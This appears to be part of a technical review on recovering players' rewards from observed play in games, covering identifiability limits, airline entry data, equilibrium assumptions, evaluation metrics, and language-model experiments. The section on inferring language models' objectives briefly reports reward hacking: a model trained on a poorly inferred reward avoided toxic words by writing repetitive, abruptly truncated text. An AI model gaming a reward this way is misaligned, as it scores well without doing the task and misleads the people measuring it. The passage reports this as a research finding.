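Both results are upper bounds, so a better method might need fewer samples. They guarantee that, for every reward function that fits the true play, the estimated set contains one whose equilibria are nearly equilibria under the first, and vice versa. However, they give no way to choose among the rewards in the set. In the earlier matching game, an observer with unlimited data could still choose a reward that leads players to fail to match and never earn anything.

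### Effects that depend on several rivals at once

Observing different rival policies can remove some of this ambiguity, but Liu and Lin show that how much it helps depends on how far apart the policies are. They assume that rivals randomise independently of one another, given the state. They define η as the largest distance between any rival's policy and a common baseline, in any state or period. For a rival who is either in or out of a market, η is twice the largest deviation from the baseline probability of entry. With a baseline of 50%, a rival who enters between 45% and 55% of the time has η = 0.1.

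Suppose part of a firm's payoff is +1 when an even number of its rivals are out and −1 when an odd number are out. This part averages zero if each rival is in 50% of the time. The table gives its average when each rival is in 55% of the time.

| Number of rivals, d | Average effect | Relative sample needed, η⁻²ᵈ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |

With two rivals, the payoff is +1 when they act alike and −1 when they don't. If one rival moves to 55% while the other stays at 50%, the average payoff doesn't change. It changes only when both move, in proportion to the product of the two shifts. With d rivals who each shift by about η, the effect is of order ηᵈ. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so detecting this effect takes a sample of order η⁻²ᵈ.

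A more natural joint effect has the same problem. If a firm loses 1 only when both rivals enter, its average loss rises by 0.0525, from 0.25 to 0.3025, when each rival's probability of entering rises from 50% to 55%. Two separate losses of 0.5, one for each rival, would produce a rise of 0.05, so only the remaining 0.0025 distinguishes the joint loss from separate ones.

Liu and Lin prove that observing the firm in environments with very different transitions cannot change the power of η. Their proof uses a payoff term that does not depend on the firm's own action. Like the extra term in the boom and slack markets, it affects behaviour only if its average differs between states. If the average is of order ηᵈ in every state, the states differ little in value. The transitions can multiply the effect by at most 2γ/(1 − γ), which is 18 for γ = 0.9, however many sets of transitions the observer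 combines.

By their theorem, either the observations fail to identify the payoffs, or the data respond to some change in the payoffs only in proportion to ηᵈ, where d is the highest order of joint effect the model allows. A specific construction achieves this power, so the bound cannot be improved in general.

The number of rival policies needed for identification is a poor guide to this increase in sample size. Suppose a firm has five rivals in a market with ten states. One model gives each rival a separate, additive effect on the firm's payoff, and the other gives the firm a different payoff for each number of active rivals, from zero to five. Both models use six numbers for each combination of state and the firm's own action, and both need seven rival policies when the observer has two suitable sets of transitions. But the additive model has d = 1, while the other allows a joint effect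 of all five rivals and has d = 5 if the rivals share a baseline. With η = 0.1, the sample has to grow by a factor of 100 in the additive model and 10 billion in the other.

The result depends on the rivals acting independently. If they responded to a shared signal, they might act alike 60% of the time even though each was still in half the time. This would move the average of the two-rival effect from 0 to 0.2. Liu and Lin's model excludes such signals unless the observer can see them and include them in the state.

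Liu and Lin simulated firms entering markets and compared confidence intervals for weighted differences between payoffs, which they call contrasts. With one rival and η = 0.6, the interval for the best-measured contrast involving the rival was twice as wide as for a contrast that did not involve the rival. With η = 0.05, it was 25 times as wide. With two rivals and η = 0.093, the interval was about 17 times as wide for separate effects and more than 3,700 times as wide for the joint effect.

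Conventional intervals can understate this uncertainty because they are calculated as if the estimated transitions and rival policies were exact. In 40 simulations with two rivals and 8,000 markets, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rival-dependent contrasts in only 75% and 77.5% of simulations. With a method that allowed for the estimation error, coverage of the full set of true payoffs was 95%.

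### American and Southwest

Liu and Lin applied their analysis to US airline records from 2016 to 2019 to see how much they could learn about American Airlines' payoffs, with Southwest as the rival. The data covered 2,204 route-quarters on 241 routes between large cities. An airline counted as active on a route if it operated at least twelve departures in a quarter.

Southwest was active in 95.4% of these, so there were few chances to see how American behaved without it. To obtain different rival policies, Liu and Lin divided the data into six groups by period and route distance. The measured spread in Southwest's policy was 1.24 on the scale of η, whose maximum is 2, but half of the cells used to calculate it had eight observations or fewer. Correcting for sampling noise reduced the spread to 0.68. Liu and Lin tried five ways of dividing the data, and in three of them the spread was no larger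 than noise alone could produce.

Some of the remaining spread may reflect differences in American's own payoffs rather than in Southwest's behaviour, because the groups also differ in fuel prices and kinds of routes.

The model has twelve states, two actions for American and two for Southwest, which makes 48 unknown payoffs. By the usual rank test, the data identified 42 of the 48 directions in the space of payoffs, including some that involve Southwest. But even the best-measured contrast involving Southwest had a 95% interval 52.7 logit units (units of log-odds) wide. American's observed behaviour spanned only 8.9 logit units, roughly the distance between being active 1% and 99% of the time.

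The best-measured contrast that did not involve Southwest had an interval 9.0 units wide. When Liu and Lin assumed that Southwest's presence had no direct effect on American's payoffs, the best interval shrank to 0.29 units. Most of this precision comes from the assumption. The data did not reject it, but they contain so little information about Southwest that they would be unlikely to reject it even if it were false.

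Reducing the interval from 52.7 units to 8.9 would take about (52.7/8.9)² ≈ 35 times as much independent information. Liu and Lin present this as a rough benchmark rather than a number of routes to collect. It would mean more than 8,000 routes, while the forty cities in their data have only 780 possible pairs. Periods or markets in which Southwest's behavior differed more would help much more than additional quarters of the same pattern.

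## What can be claimed about a player's true objective

Suppose an observer has a long and varied record of play and has found a reward function that explains it. To conclude that this reward is what the player wants, the observer needs five premises:

1. The players were in the kind of equilibrium that the observer assumed.
2. The recovered reward makes the observed play an equilibrium of that kind.
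3. Every other reward that does so differs from the recovered one only in limited, known ways.
4. Those differences do not matter for the observer's purpose.
5. The reward that accounts for the player's choices is the player's objective.

### Whether the players were in equilibrium

Two accounts of how people play can fit the same data and imply different payoffs. *Discerning Solution Concepts* (Kashaev and Salcedo, 2019) gives an example with two firms that decide simultaneously whether to enter a market. A firm that enters pays a cost, which varies between markets and can be negative. If it is the only entrant, it also earns η. A firm with a cost below zero therefore always enters, and one with a cost above η never does. A firm with a cost between zero and η wants to enter only if the other stays out. When both firms' costs are in this range, the game has two pure equilibria, and exactly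 one firm enters in each.

Researchers usually assume that the firms reach one of these equilibria. But cautious firms might both stay out because each fears that the other will enter. Suppose the firms are cautious, their costs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and η is 0.84. Neither firm then enters in 13% of markets. A researcher who assumes that the firms play an equilibrium, and that the lower-cost firm enters whenever there are two equilibria, can match the frequency of every outcome by setting η to 0.36.

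The error matters when the researcher gives advice. Suppose a government offers the first firm a subsidy of 0.44 for entering a market alone. The researcher's model predicts that the share of markets without service will fall from 13% to 7.7%, but it will rise to 14%. The subsidy makes the first firm a possible entrant in markets where the second previously faced no threat of competition, and both firms now stay out of those markets.

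Kashaev and Salcedo also show that a researcher with suitable data can tell whether the play came from a Nash equilibrium. Each firm needs a measured characteristic that changes its own profit without affecting the other's, such as the distance from the market to the firm's existing network. It is enough that the firms at least avoid choices that no belief about the other could justify and that these characteristics vary over an unlimited range, but real records rarely contain so much variation.

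Players can also be wrong about each other. Suppose the column driver in Chicken goes straight 5% of the time, but the row driver believes it is 20% and always swerves. An observer who assumes equilibrium takes row's belief to be correct. If the observer also knows row's other payoffs, they will infer that row's payoff from a crash is −20 or lower, when it is actually −10.

A fine on the column driver alone could help separate the two. It does not change row's payoffs, so any change in row's behaviour must come from what row expects column to do. Economists call this kind of assumption an exclusion restriction. Liu and Lin cite Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020) among the researchers who use such restrictions to identify parts of players' payoffs or beliefs.

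Experiments with language models show how far play can be from equilibrium. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models play a game in which Row chooses Top or Bottom and Column chooses Left or Right. Column gets 1 unit if they match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right) and 2 if they don't. Row gets 1 for a mismatch, 2 for Bottom and Right, and k for Top and Left. In equilibrium, each player's frequencies depend on the other's payoffs, so Row plays Top half the time whatever k is, and Column plays Left with probability 1/k.

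Models that reasoned before answering responded to their own prize instead. When k was 8, they played Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, close to the 96% of human subjects who chose Top in an earlier experiment.

An observer who assumed the players were in equilibrium would misjudge both players' payoffs. As Column, the model GPT-6 Luna played Left 23.1% of the time when k was 8. Column plays Left with probability 1/k in equilibrium, so the observer would infer that k was 4.3. Row nearly always plays Top, so to explain why Column ever plays Left, the observer would also have to conclude that Column values mismatching at least 19 times as much when Row plays Bottom as when Row plays Top. The prize is actually the same in both cases.

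### A close fit is weak evidence

Observers can easily check whether a recovered reward fits the play, but a good fit is weak evidence that the reward is the player's true objective. Haile and colleagues showed that, with noisy players, an observer who leaves the payoffs free can fit the data from a single game perfectly.

The result also depends on how the observer groups the data. When k is 2 in Foster's game, both players should play each of their two actions half the time, and the pooled replies of the models that reasoned were close to that. But in all 1,440 of its replies as Row, Gemma 4 chose whichever action the prompt listed first. The even split arose because Foster had balanced the order of the actions across prompts.

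An analyst can even fit a model of play using payoffs that the game does not have. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) fits the logit model of noisy choice to language models' play, using assumed payoffs that include a bonus of 2 for bluffing, which the actual game does not pay. The paper discloses this. It treats the fitted noise parameter only as a measure of how sharply the language models' choices respond to the assumed payoffs, and does not compare it with estimates for people.

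### Which differences matter for which use

Whether the remaining ambiguity is harmless depends on what the observer wants to do. The table lists four uses, from least to most demanding.

| Use | What the reward must get right | Changes of reward that do no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the play | The observed actions are best against the observed opponents | Almost any that keep this true |
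| Predicting play against new opponents | How the player's own actions compare against each thing the opponents might do | Potential shaping; in a one-shot game, amounts that depend only on the opponents' actions |
| Predicting play under new dynamics | Also how much the player cares about reaching each state and about what the opponents do there | An added constant; rewards that no player can influence |
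| Judging who is better off | Also the level of each player's payoffs, on a scale common to all players | None |

Rescaling a player's rewards is also harmless for the first three uses if the player optimises exactly.

Of the two altered versions of Chicken from earlier sections, the partnership version supports more of this list. It gives each driver 2 more whenever the other goes straight, and it fails only when the drivers can influence each other's future behaviour or when someone asks whether they harm each other. The rewards that Fu and colleagues recovered with the single-agent reduction give each driver a dominant action and can only reproduce the play.

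### New opponents

Fu and colleagues propose a standard for rewards that an observer wants to use against new opponents, which they call player-agnostic rationality. Let R be a player's true reward and R̂ the recovered one. The recovered reward meets the standard to within ε if, for every policy π₋ᵢ that the opponents might follow,

|max R̂(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − max R(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)| < ε,

where each maximum is taken over the player's own policies πᵢ. In other words, the recovered reward must give the right best value against every opponent.

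An inferred reward can give the correct best value but the wrong best reply. Suppose a player gets 1 for matching the opponent's action and 0 otherwise, but the observer infers that the player gets 1 for a mismatch and 0 otherwise. If the opponent plays action 1 with probability q, the best value is the larger of q and 1 − q under either reward. The inferred reward therefore meets the standard exactly, even though it reverses the player's objective. Both rewards also fit an equilibrium in which each player chooses each action with probability 1/2.

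A reward can also fail this standard even though it predicts perfectly. In the partnership version of Chicken, the best value against a driver who always goes straight is 1 instead of −1, but every best reply is correct. A more useful measure for prediction is how much the player would lose, under the true reward, by following the policy derived from the recovered reward.

Fu and colleagues' main experiment on new opponents comes close to measuring this. They simulated auctions with four bidders, whose average valuations of the item were 1, 1.33, 1.66 and 2. In first-price auctions, where the winner pays their own bid, bidders bid less than the item is worth to them, but an observer who knows the rules can often infer its value to them from their bids. In the textbook case of two bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each bids half their value, so a bid of 0.3 implies a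 value of 0.6. When Fu and colleagues inferred only each bidder's average valuation, their estimates were close to the true values in first-price auctions and in two other common auction types.

They then lowered the average valuations of the first bidder's three rivals by 1 and let the bidders reach a new equilibrium. The table shows the first bidder's average payoff in a first-price auction under four strategies. The oracle knows the true reward. The next two strategies use rewards learned in the original auction, and cloning copies the original bidding. (The figures are averages over ten runs according to the table's caption and five according to the text.)

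| Strategy | Original rivals | New rivals | Share of oracle's payoff, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.257 | 0.464 | 100% → 100% |
| Learned valuation (one parameter) | 0.252 | 0.458 | 98% → 99% |
| Learned neural network reward | 0.223 | 0.366 | 87% → 79% |
| Cloning | 0.208 | 0.386 | 81% → 83% |

The one-parameter reward lost almost no performance when the rivals changed. The neural network did worse against the new rivals, relative to the oracle, and was no better than copying the old bids, with a difference well within the variation between runs. Fu and colleagues attribute the network's result to ambiguity. They argue that it learned a reward that worked at the original equilibrium but did not have the right form elsewhere.

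The success of the one-parameter reward depends on assumptions that were true in the simulation. The observer knew the auction's rules and knew that the bidder cared only about their own profit. If the bidder had also wanted a particular rival to lose, the method would have attributed the effects of that desire to the bidder's valuation of the item.

### Computing a new equilibrium

An observer who wants to predict how all the players will adjust has to compute an equilibrium from the recovered rewards. Freihaut and Ramponi judge the result by the Nash gap, which they also call the Nash imitation gap. With π̂ for the computed policies and Vᵢ for player i's value under the true rewards, it is

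max over i and πᵢ of Vᵢ(πᵢ, π̂₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π̂).

They also bound this gap in terms of errors in the rewards. If the observer knows the transition probabilities, player i's gain from deviating is at most

Σ w̃(s, a) [R(s, a) − R̂(s, a)] + Σ ŵ(s, a) [R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)].

Here a is a joint action, meaning the combination of all the players' actions. The weights ŵ count the discounted visits to each state and joint action under the computed policies, and w̃ counts them when player i deviates. The observed play does not appear in the formula. A recovered reward can therefore be exactly right for every observed state and joint action and still produce a poor equilibrium, if the computed policies or a deviation from them reach states or joint actions that were not observed.

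This happened when an observer mistook hunters with candidate A's payoffs for players of a stag hunt. The observer inferred the correct payoff for the one recorded outcome, but in the computed equilibrium both hunters hunted hare. Each hunter could gain 1 by switching to stag, so the gap is 1, although each earns 3 less than in the original play.

A gap of zero doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. If the true game is a stag hunt, the gap is zero when both players hunt hare, although both would be better off if they both hunted stag.

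### Changing the rules and judging who gains

Some predictions need only part of the reward. Liu and Lin state that an observer who knows a player's payoffs up to a constant can work out the player's best reply to a specified opponent policy in a specified new environment, but not the player's absolute welfare. They credit earlier work by Aguirregabiria and Suzuki and by Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues.

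Predicting the effect of a known subsidy on a single noisy agent requires even less. Suppose each candidate reward differs from the true reward only by potential shaping with some function h, and the government pays a subsidy that depends on the state and action. Adding the subsidy to both rewards leaves them differing by the same shaping, so all the candidates predict the same behaviour. They also predict the same gain for the agent, because shaping adds h(s) to the agent's value both before and after the subsidy and cancels from the difference. The observer can therefore work out how much the subsidy helps without knowing the agent's value before it.

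In a game, this reasoning holds only while the opponents' behaviour stays the same. Take the player who chooses action 1 in 73.1% of rounds against an opponent who mixes equally, and who may want to match the opponent, to differ from the opponent, or simply to play action 1. A subsidy of 0.5 for action 1 raises the frequency to 81.8% for all three. But if the opponent responds by playing action 1 in 80% of rounds, the player's new frequency is:

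- 81.8% if the player always prefers action 1;
- 96.4% if the player wants to match;
- 42.6% if the player wants to differ.

An observer who can't tell these players apart therefore cannot say whether the subsidy will make action 1 more common or less.

When the dynamics change, the observer also needs to know the potential h or fix it with a normalisation. Hao and colleagues compare two ways of transferring an estimated reward to the new environment. The usual method estimates the reward in the old environment and then uses it to compute a policy for the new one, so estimation errors carry over directly to the new policy even if the normalisation is right. Their alternative solves both problems together, which removes the main effect of those errors. With unlimited data, both methods give the same answer, so the alternative does not correct a wrong normalisation.

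Comparing the welfare of different players is harder still. If an observer multiplies the row driver's payoffs and temperature by ten, row's predicted behaviour is unchanged, but every gain or loss to row counts ten times as much. A policy that lowers row's payoff by 1 and raises column's by 2 on the original scale looks beneficial overall, but on the new scale row loses 10 and the policy looks harmful. An observer can use known fines or payments to express both players' payoffs in money. These amounts show what each driver would pay to avoid a crash, which may depend on the driver's wealth as well as on how much they would suffer.

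### What a correlation with the true reward can detect

In a simulation, researchers know the true rewards and can compare them with the recovered ones. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this for MA-AIRL, a method that assumes noisy players and learns policies and rewards together. They compared MA-AIRL with MA-GAIL, the imitation method that Fu and colleagues also tested.

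In a task where one player directs another to a landmark, the policies from MA-AIRL earned −12.73 and those from MA-GAIL −12.81, while the experts earned −12.71. The learned rewards had a correlation with the true rewards of 0.85 for MA-AIRL and 0.61 for MA-GAIL. The two methods therefore imitated the experts almost equally well but learned quite different rewards. In a competitive game like Keep-Away, the correlation averaged 0.69 for MA-AIRL and 0.45 for MA-GAIL. Even the higher of these accounts for only about half of the variation in the true reward.

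A learned reward can be seriously wrong even if its discounted totals correlate perfectly with the true ones. In the two-state world, the substitute reward gives every path from s1 a discounted total 9 below the true one, so the correlation is 1 across those paths. Yet when the two actions swapped effects in s1, an agent maximizing the substitute reward stayed there forever and received no true reward. MA-AIRL reduces this risk by learning a separate potential function to absorb shaping.

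A correlation calculated on recorded play also leaves out outcomes that never occurred. Suppose the drivers in Chicken follow a coin toss that tells one to swerve and the other to go straight. In the record, the row driver's true payoffs are −1 for swerving and +1 for going straight. A learned reward that gives the same payoffs regardless of what the other driver does has a correlation of 1 with the true reward. But it predicts that the row driver will go straight even against a driver who always goes straight, which causes a crash.

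Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, evaluate their method, MAMQL, by the mean squared difference between true and learned rewards. This measure is stricter than a correlation because it counts errors in the level and scale of the rewards. In three simulated games, they report errors 3 to 300 times smaller than those of rival methods. But the demonstrations constrain only the average of MAMQL's rewards over the other players' actions, as in the formula that Freihaut and Ramponi derived. A small overall error is also weak evidence that the learned rewards describe the right strategic relationship.

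One of their games could test this directly. Two players collect gems on a grid, and a purple gem gives a reward only if both players stand on purple gems at the same time. A correct reward function must therefore make the reward for standing on a purple gem depend on where the other player is. A function that assigned the same average reward wherever the other player stood would not capture the need to cooperate, even if it predicted average rewards well.

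MAMQL's policies earned 13.05 in the gem game, compared with the experts' 14.42, and almost exactly matched the experts at a simulated road junction. In a cooking game, the policies earned 13.23 and the experts 24.3. All the experts were trained programs, and Haynam and colleagues acknowledge that people may have biases that the paper's model of noisy choice cannot represent.

### From the reward to the objective

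A player's behaviour depends both on what they want and on how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. For example, a driver who always makes the best choice according to the payoffs in Chicken might be maximising those payoffs. The driver might also have the opposite payoffs and always make the worst available choice, or have no preferences and follow a rule that happens to produce the same actions.

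Observing the driver in more environments does not help identify the true account, because all three accounts predict the same behaviour everywhere. Preferring the simplest account does not identify it either, because the first and second differ by only two changes of sign and so are almost equally simple.

It is reasonable to assume that people usually act in their own interests, and therefore that careful drivers don't secretly want to crash. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions can resolve the ambiguity, but argue that they have to come from something other than the behaviour. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah and colleagues (2019) either learn a person's biases from tasks where the reward is already known or start by assuming that the person is close to optimal. In *Human Irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch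 and Dragan find that a biased person can reveal more about their reward than a rational one, provided the observer models the bias correctly.

An observer who uses an incorrect model of a player's behaviour can infer the wrong motive. Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyses how far a person's behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. The observer may, for example, assume the wrong discount factor. Suppose a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma has the original payoffs but a discount factor of only 0.2. Against an opponent who copies the player's last move, this player does best by always defecting, because future cooperation is worth so little.

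An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 would expect a player with those payoffs to cooperate, so they would reject those payoffs. The altered payoffs, with 3 subtracted whenever the opponent cooperates, fit the play. The observer would then conclude that the player prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation, when the player is just impatient.

Even a reward that correctly explains a player's choices may describe a means rather than an end. A firm that enters a market at a loss may value being there, or may only want to discourage a rival from entering next year. If the motive is deterrence but the observer's model leaves out next year, the recovered reward will assign value to being in the market. It will still predict entry after the rival has gone bankrupt and the firm has no reason to enter.

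### Inferring the objectives of language models

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models whose training reward they knew. They used reinforcement learning to train seven models, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the reward. For each prompt, they paired a short continuation from the trained model with one from the original model, then looked for a reward that favours the trained model's version. This reward is a weighted sum of features from the model's internal representation of the text, and a Bayesian method gives a probability distribution over the weights.

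The setting lacks much of the ambiguity found in games. Each text counts as a single action with no later consequences, so potential shaping does not arise, and there are no opponents to average over.

Bou and colleagues tested the recovered reward by using it to train the original model again. Toxicity on a separate set of prompts fell about as much as it did with the classifier. However, a reward inferred from only the first fifth of the data led to reward hacking, in which the model scored well without doing the task properly, avoiding toxic words by writing repetitive text that broke off abruptly. On a second task, helpfulness, the recovered reward ranked pairs of texts correctly about 73% of the time.

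These results support the claim that the recovered reward can reproduce the training's effect on similar prompts. Bou and colleagues go further and call it a faithful representation of the model's true objective. But the classifier captures what the researchers rewarded, which may differ from what the model learned to pursue. Any reward that reduces toxicity as much would also have passed the test.

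They also report that the distribution over weights narrows as data accumulates, and take this as evidence that ambiguity is shrinking. This evidence can be misleading because their approximation treats the weights as independent. If two features always rise and fall together, the data can determine the sum of their weights but not how that sum is split between them. An exact calculation would leave the split uncertain, while the approximation would make both weights look precisely known.

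*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) studies single choices instead. A model picks an option by producing one token (a word or piece of a word), and the researchers read the scores behind that choice directly, which avoids the sampling error of estimating frequencies from repeated trials. They also test whether a utility function is a suitable description of the choices by calculating six indices of how well the choices conform to the axioms of utility theory and related conditions.

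Foster's experiment shows why such tests are necessary. Answering without reasoning, the model Qwen3.8 chose an action 29 percentage points less often when it was labeled J than when it was labeled F. A reward function that explained these choices would have to assign a higher reward to the same action when it was labeled F.

Access to a tool also changed the models' play. When Claude Haiku 5.5 could call a random number generator, it did so in nearly every game, and its play came close to equilibrium. An observer who attributed all behaviour to rewards would infer one set of payoffs for Haiku with the tool and another without it. A simpler explanation is that the tool let Haiku carry out a mixed strategy it could already work out. In all 20 sampled replies where it played Column without the tool, Haiku calculated the equilibrium mixture and then argued for a single action.

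The observer also can't assume that winning the prizes was the models' objective. The prompts listed the dollar amounts without telling the models to maximise them, and no one paid the models anything. The experiment supports claims about how the models' choices respond to stated prizes and to the way a question is presented. It doesn't show that a model has a lasting objective that it would pursue in other settings.

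### When a predictive reward is enough

Many observers only need to predict a player's behaviour, not to know what the player ultimately wants. A bidder needs to know how rivals will bid, and a traffic planner needs to know which roads drivers will take after a closure. They can use a reward function as a compact way to predict behaviour, and test it on new auctions or closures. The one-parameter valuation in Fu and colleagues' auctions was useful because it predicted well against new rivals, even if the bidders also cared about other things.

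An observer can also keep the whole feasible set and report only what is true of every reward function in it. The player discussed earlier takes action 1 in 73.1% of rounds against an opponent who plays each of two actions half the time. The observer knows that the advantages of action 1 against those two actions, Δ₁ and Δ₂, add up to 2. Other evidence might also show that each advantage lies between −2 and 4.

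If a new opponent plays action 1 in 60% of rounds, the log-odds that the player chooses action 1 are 0.6 Δ₁ + 0.4 Δ₂, which must lie between 0.4 and 1.6, so the player will choose action 1 in 60% to 83% of rounds. The observer knows that the player will still favour action 1, but not whether the player wants to match the opponent, to differ, or neither. If the opponent plays action 1 in 80% of rounds, the range widens to 31% to 94%, and the observer can no longer tell which action the player will favour.
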